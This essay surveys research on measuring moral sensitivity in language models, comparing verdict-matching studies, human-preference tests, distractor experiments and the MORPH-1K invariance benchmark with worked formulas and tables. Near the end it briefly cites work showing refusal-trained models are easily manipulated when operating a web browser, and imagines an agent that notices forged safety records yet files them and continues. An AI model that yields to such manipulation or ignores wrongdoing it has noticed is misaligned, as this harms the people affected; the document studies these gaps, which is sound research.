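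A finding that nobody could recognise as true, even after a full explanation, would be much harder to assess. The only evidence for it might be the system's record on other questions, which researchers could try to establish with historical data. They could train a system only on texts written before 1700, leaving out the few that condemned slavery, and see whether it still identified slavery as a wrong that nearly everyone had overlooked. If it did, and also found other wrongs that people recognised only later, without raising many false alarms, people would have some reason to take seriously even the findings they could not recognise as true. But the researchers would judge its answers by present-day moral opinion, so if it identified a wrong that people have still not noticed, they would count that as an error.

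## Tests of moral sensitivity in language models

Researchers usually test language models against present-day moral opinion. They give a model a short moral problem, ask what the person in it should do, and count how often its answer matches what people said. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral abilities of language models. All but one had the models give verdicts, and 52 compared the models' answers with a reference standard, such as the answers of crowdworkers or experts.

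### Why matching verdicts is weak evidence

As with Delphi, a system that agrees with people may be copying their mistakes. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, compare this to arithmetic. Nobody would call a program good at maths for perfectly predicting how people answer maths questions, because it would reproduce common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller.

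Even when the people are right, a model may agree with them for bad reasons. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that matter morally. If a hospital asks a model which of two patients should receive a kidney, the model might choose the sicker patient because she is sicker, or because the hospital listed her first. A model that chose for either reason would pass a test that always listed the sicker patient first, but only one that chose her because she was sicker would be safe to use.

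Snoswell and colleagues add that reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral questions, and that the majority view may be inconsistent. Suppose it is wrong to eat octopus at your grandmother's birthday dinner if and only if octopuses suffer and their suffering matters more than her feelings. One person accepts both claims, another accepts only the first, and a third accepts only the second. Each claim has a two-to-one majority, but so does the view that eating the octopus is fine. A model that matched the majority on all three questions would give inconsistent answers.

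Some researchers would rather test whether a model is reasonable. A reasonable model's verdicts stay within the range that sensible people accept, it can justify them, it treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are understandable. Of the 69 papers reviewed, only ten assessed whether verdicts were reasonable, three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information, and none investigated whether the reasons a model gave were the basis of its verdict.

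Their main complaint is that nearly all the papers, like the tests of Delphi, used written cases whose writers had already picked out the morally relevant details. Only one paper gave models a raw stream of information and left them to find the moral issues in it.

Some researchers have asked people to rate moral answers instead of checking verdicts. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) adapts the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their answers. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Dillion and colleagues in which a language model rivalled an expert ethicist in *perceived* moral expertise. Such ratings show that people find the advice impressive, but readers won't notice when it leaves out something important that they haven't thought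 of themselves.

### Five abilities and six models

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov and colleagues tried to measure moral sensitivity more directly. They divided moral competence into five abilities: identifying the morally relevant features of a situation, weighing their importance, giving reasons why they matter, reaching a conclusion, and recognising what further information would help. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3. All six models came out between May 2024 and February 2025, so they were already old when the paper appeared in the IASEAI conference proceedings in July 2026.

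The first experiment used 12 cases from published collections. In one of them, Heinz's wife will die unless he gets a drug he can't afford. The six models and 22 lay people answered questions about the cases, and 590 other people then compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one for each ability.

For the second experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 30 stories from an unpublished collection to remove morally loaded words and hide the relevant features among irrelevant ones. A moral philosopher then chose the best 12. In one story, Ethan visits a home to see whether it is suitable for a rescue cat. The details include the weather, a passing train and Ethan's height, but also that the three children are thin, wear clothes with holes in them and try to hug him. Ethan's boss tells him not to tell anyone what he saw. A good answer has to recognise that the children may need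 help, although this is not stated in the story. This time professional philosophers answered too, and 586 people compared the answers.

The researchers gave each model a score, β, with lay people at zero. The probability that an assessor prefers the model's answer to the lay person's is:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

The table gives the scores of the models that differed significantly from lay people.

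| Ability | Published cases | Cases with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant features | GPT-4o 0.33, o1 0.24, DeepSeek 0.17, Claude 0.14 | Claude −0.35, Gemini −0.21, DeepSeek −0.14 |
| Weighing them | GPT-4o 0.28, o1 0.25, Claude 0.18 | Claude −0.34, Gemini −0.17 |
| Giving reasons | GPT-4o 0.18 | None |
| Reaching a conclusion | Llama 0.20 | None |
| Recognising missing information | DeepSeek 0.22, Llama 0.20, GPT-4o 0.17, Gemini 0.16 | Gemini did better than lay people |

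No model did significantly worse than lay people on the published cases. On the new cases, three of the six models did worse than lay people at identifying what mattered, which is the ability most like moral perception. The other three, GPT-4o, o1 and Llama, did about as well as lay people.

The differences are modest, although Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal. By the formula, GPT-4o's score of 0.33 means assessors would prefer its answer about 58 per cent of the time, and Claude's score of −0.35 means they would prefer Claude's about 41 per cent of the time. The comparison also favoured the lay people, because for each case the researchers picked the best of several lay answers but used the first answer that each model gave. This makes the models' success in the first experiment more impressive, and their failure in the second counts less against them.

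The philosophers did no better than lay people at any of the five abilities. Perhaps they are no more sensitive, or perhaps the assessors, who were not philosophers, couldn't recognise a better answer. The assessors didn't agree very strongly with one another. On average, about 73 per cent of those who compared the same two answers chose the more popular one. With around ten assessors for each comparison, the figure would have been 61 to 64 per cent if they had chosen at random.

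It is also unclear why the models did worse. The new cases had irrelevant details, but they also used less loaded language, and the models could not have seen them in training. To find out what the irrelevant details did, the researchers would have needed to test the same stories with and without them.

### Bad smells and pleasant picnics

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* They took their idea from experiments in which people seemed more helpful when they could smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, though critics dispute how much such experiments show. The researchers collected 30 short texts and 30 pictures that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, such as a description of a picnic or a foul smell. They put one before each moral question.

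In one set of questions, the model had to choose between two actions, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run or ignoring him. The researchers calculated how likely it was to choose the action that followed a given moral rule:

*p*(follows the rule) / (*p*(follows the rule) + *p*(breaks the rule))

In clear-cut cases, unpleasant texts reduced this probability for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, by more than 30 per cent on average. Much of this came from adding any text at all, since pleasant and neutral texts also made Llama choose worse. Compared with neutral texts, unpleasant ones had an average effect of at most a little over 10 per cent on any model. Unpleasant texts also made models judge other people more harshly. Qwen3-4B became over 20 per cent more likely to call everyday actions from Delphi's Norm Bank wrong. GPT-4.1, by far the largest of the four models that Shaw and colleagues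 tested with text, showed no reliable change in these judgements. Pictures had much weaker effects, of little more than 1 per cent.

Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and letting them reason before answering reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Shaw and colleagues read Qwen's reasoning and found that it used the earlier experience to predict what the person would do, because he might be in a bad mood. So Qwen may have been predicting how someone would behave when the researchers wanted it to choose how he should. A system trained to continue text plausibly can easily make this mistake, which is different from failing to detect what matters.

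### Comparing a model with itself

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion than *Discerning What Matters*, which came from the same group, MINT Lab, a year earlier. It introduced MORPH-1K, a test that doesn't use human answers. These are slow and expensive to collect, and some people now use AI to fill in online surveys. Having one language model mark another's answers is the obvious alternative, but it requires already knowing that the marker is morally sensitive.

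MORPH-1K instead tests for invariance, meaning that a model's answer stays the same when nothing morally important changes. The model lists the morally relevant features of a clean case and then of a noisy version. If it is sensitive to the right features and the noise is irrelevant, the two lists should have nearly the same content.

The researchers used GPT-5.4 to write 4,532 short cases, filtered them with a dictionary of moral words, and selected 1,000. These cover 50 combinations of moral concerns, such as harm and loyalty, in four settings that range from personal relationships to dealings with outsiders. The researchers then added three kinds of distraction:

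- One of the emotional texts from Shaw and colleagues, which could be unpleasant, neutral or pleasant.
- Irrelevant details within the case itself, which GPT-5.4 wrote.
- An unrelated conversation between a user and a chatbot, placed before the case.

The emotional texts came in three types, which made five noisy conditions in all. Eight models each produced three lists for every version of a case, and the researchers merged each set of three and removed duplicates.

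To compare two lists, they used another program to turn each feature into an embedding, a sequence of 4,096 numbers that represents its meaning. One can think of an embedding as an arrow, with arrows for similar meanings pointing in similar directions. The similarity of two embeddings **a** and **b** is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

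This is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For each feature in list *A*, the researchers found the most similar feature in list *B*, and then took the average. For a list with *n* features, this gives:

*S*(*A* → *B*) = (1/*n*) Σ max cos(**a**, **b**)

Here the maximum is over features in *B*, and the sum is over features in *A*. The researchers also calculated *S*(*B* → *A*), because a noisy list might contain everything in the clean one plus a lot of nonsense.

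Two lists about unrelated cases will still be somewhat similar, since both are about morality and come from the same model. To set a baseline, the researchers calculated each model's average similarity across 500 pairs of unrelated cases. A model that scored no higher than this baseline on clean and noisy versions of the same case would have given no evidence that it was tracking the same moral content.

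| Model | Floor | Average similarity across the noisy conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.855 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.60 | 0.853 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.61 | 0.853 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.69 | 0.850 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.849 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.834 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.64 | 0.824 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.63 | 0.803 |

Every model was well above its floor in every condition. In 34 of the 40 combinations of model and condition, though, the noise significantly changed how many features the model listed. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues think the models mostly divided up the same moral content differently. For example, a model might list "the old people need care" and "the family has a duty to provide it" separately in one answer and together in another. They concede that some changes in number could reflect moral differences too small for their measure to detect.

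### The Patel family

One of the 1,000 cases concerns the Patel family, who meet every New Year to divide the care of their ageing relatives. Anika wants to skip the ritual and pay an agency. Her father says the tradition binds the family together, but Anika thinks it pressures the same women into unpaid work every year. The version with irrelevant details adds that Anika is a nurse, a clock ticks, cups touch the table, and her mother sighs softly.

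Suppose a model lists four features of the clean case and four of the noisy one. The lists and similarities are invented to show how the measure works.

| Feature of the clean case | Closest feature of the noisy case | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| The old people need care | The relatives' need for care | 0.92 |
| The tradition teaches family duty | The ritual holds the family together | 0.90 |
| Anika's freedom to change her role | Anika's wish for a new arrangement | 0.88 |
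| The same women do unpaid work | Anika is a nurse | 0.62 |

The average is (0.92 + 0.90 + 0.88 + 0.62) / 4 = 0.83, which is far above a floor of about 0.61 and similar to the real models' scores. But the response omits the unfairness to the women, which may be the most important feature of the case, and includes Anika's job instead. It passes because three good matches make up for the bad one.

The example shows that a model could score 0.83 and still make this mistake, not that any of the eight models did. To interpret the real scores, we would also need a ceiling, such as the similarity between two lists that a model produces for the same clean case on different occasions. If that were also about 0.85, the noise would have made almost no difference, but if it were 0.95, the noise would have changed a good deal.

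To check that their measure can detect failure, the researchers ran the test on Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model from 2024. It scored much lower and sometimes received the lowest possible score. This shows that the measure can detect when a model has mostly failed to follow the case, but not whether it can detect a single missing feature. The researchers could test this by deleting the most important feature from good lists and seeing how far the scores fall.

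Some of the added details may be relevant, although two experts who checked 30 of the altered cases agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant. A nurse might know better than her father what care the relatives need, and the mother's sigh might mean that she is one of the women who do the work. A model that took the sigh's possible meaning into account would lose marks for doing so.

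### Why the results differ

The models tested in MORPH-1K are about a year or two newer than those in *Discerning What Matters*, and the researchers set them to reason at length before answering. This probably made some difference, but the two tests differ so much that we can't credit the whole change to better models.

*Discerning What Matters* removed morally loaded words from its stories. In MORPH-1K, however, the instructions for adding irrelevant details required GPT-5.4 to keep the original wording, so all the moral language remained. The noisy version of the Patel case still says that the ritual "pressures the same women to take on unpaid work", and ends by stating the dilemma. Ignoring an irrelevant detail such as a ticking clock is much easier than working out from thin children in torn clothes that something may be wrong. The emotional texts and chatbot conversations are easier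 still to ignore, because they come before a question that specifies which story to examine.

The two tests also use different standards. *Discerning What Matters* scored a model poorly if people preferred someone else's answer, whereas MORPH-1K does so only if the model's answer changes between the two versions of a case. A model that gave equally mediocre answers to both versions of every case could therefore lose to lay people on the first test and pass the second.

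MORPH-1K is easier to reconcile with the study by Shaw and colleagues, although it uses the same emotional texts. Shaw and colleagues tested choices and verdicts, whereas MORPH-1K tests which features a model lists. A model might list the same four features of the Patel case before and after reading about a foul smell, but give more weight to the father's wishes afterwards and so change its advice. Running both tests on the same models would show how often this happens.

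### What a stable answer can hide

Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues acknowledge that invariance is necessary for moral sensitivity but not sufficient. A model that gave the same bland list for every case would be perfectly stable. The floor helps detect such a model, because its floor would be very high and it could not score above it. The floor does not help detect a model that responds to each case in detail but is consistently wrong. For example, a model that never counts the suffering of animals could list the grandmother's feelings, the cost of the meal and the duties of a guest whenever someone serves octopus, and noise would not change its list.

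The test therefore relies on evidence that the models do well on clean cases. This evidence comes from earlier work, including *Discerning What Matters*, in which most of the models were older and the cases were different. Some of that work was also unfavourable to the models. *MoReBench* (2025), which provides 1,000 moral scenarios and more than 23,000 human-written criteria for what a good analysis should include, found shortcomings in the leading models of the time.

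Zhu and Lazar argue that *MoReBench* underestimated the models. It marked down a model's free answer for every consideration left out, even though a good answer need not mention everything. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write a list of criteria for each scenario, as the human experts had done. On 100 scenarios, lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84 to 89 per cent of what the experts had included, compared with 68 to 72 per cent for the models' free answers. The models also included many considerations that the experts had not.

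This is useful evidence about newer models on clean cases, but one result calls for caution. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered 86 per cent of the experts' criteria, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, although its free answers scored only 54. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have a great deal of moral knowledge. The coverage may instead be high because a long list of standard considerations, such as who might be harmed and whether anyone has made a promise, includes most of what an expert writes about almost any scenario. Someone who has memorised such a list knows something about morality, but may not be able to tell which items matter most in a particular case.

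Zhu and Lazar also point out that the similarity of embeddings depends partly on wording and sentence structure, so two criteria can be close without making the same moral point, or make the same point and be far apart. Zhu and Lazar therefore used a language model to check the matches, which brings back the problem of trusting the model that does the marking. MORPH-1K avoids that problem, but it shares the limitation of embeddings and doesn't check whether a match is morally correct. It might count "The ritual is fair to the women" and "the ritual is unfair to the women" as close because they share nearly all their words.

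Finally, GPT-5.4, one of the eight language models that the researchers tested, also wrote the cases and the irrelevant details in MORPH-1K. Language models learn from much of the same text, so the moral features that GPT-5.4 includes in a story may be the ones that other models easily detect. The stories are also unlikely to include any wrongs that all the models tend to miss.

### Noticing without being asked

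These tests share a more basic limitation. Asking the model which features of a story are morally relevant, or what someone ought to do, reveals that there is a moral issue to find. John failed to notice the woman with the shopping bags on the subway, but he would probably have pointed to her if someone had asked whether anyone near him needed a seat. On the attentional view, moral sensitivity consists largely in noticing such things while doing something else.

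MORPH-1K and Lazar's work with Zhu support the claim that when someone gives a recent model a written case and asks what matters in it, the model usually gives a sensible and fairly stable answer. The early programs that needed people to score each feature for them could not have given such answers. But this claim is narrower than Lazar's view that the best current systems, by all appearances, have the morally informed perception that machine ethics once lacked. Results with images are weaker, and Zhu and Lazar mention a 2025 test in which models did far worse than people at understanding social norms in first-person videos.

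Snoswell and colleagues propose testing models on the material that working AI agents deal with. An agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, such as sorting email or booking travel. In such a test, an agent searching for last year's invoices might come across a message suggesting that a colleague is forging safety records. Nobody would tell it to look for wrongdoing, and most of what it read would have no moral importance. The researchers could then see whether it mentioned the message.

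### Recognising reasons and acting on them

An agent that noticed the forged records might still file them and continue its task. Snoswell and colleagues distinguish understanding moral reasons from acting on them, and think that language models are much better at the first. They cite work by Kumar and colleagues (2024) showing that models trained to refuse harmful requests are easy to manipulate when they operate a web browser. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues likewise say that MORPH-1K measures only how well models analyse written cases, and that nobody can infer from this how the models would behave in practice.

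The gap might also be useful. Snoswell and colleagues suggest that developers could use a model's moral understanding to train better behaviour, since checking an answer is usually easier than producing a good one. The model would assess many attempts at a task, and training would reward those it judged best. This depends on the model's judgements being sound, because training would not penalise any wrong that the model consistently overlooked.

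People show the same gap. Audi could not tell from the priest's behaviour in the parable whether he failed to see that the wounded man needed help or saw it and walked on. With a language model, researchers can run two copies on the same material, asking one what matters morally and giving the other a task to do. If the first copy mentions the wounded man and the second walks past him, the model may have recognised the reason to help and failed to act on it, or the second copy may never have noticed him because nobody had asked it to look. To tell which happened, the researchers would have to check the second copy's record of its reasoning. A mention of the man there would show that the copy noticed him and walked on. Without one, they still could not tell, much as Audi could not with the priest.
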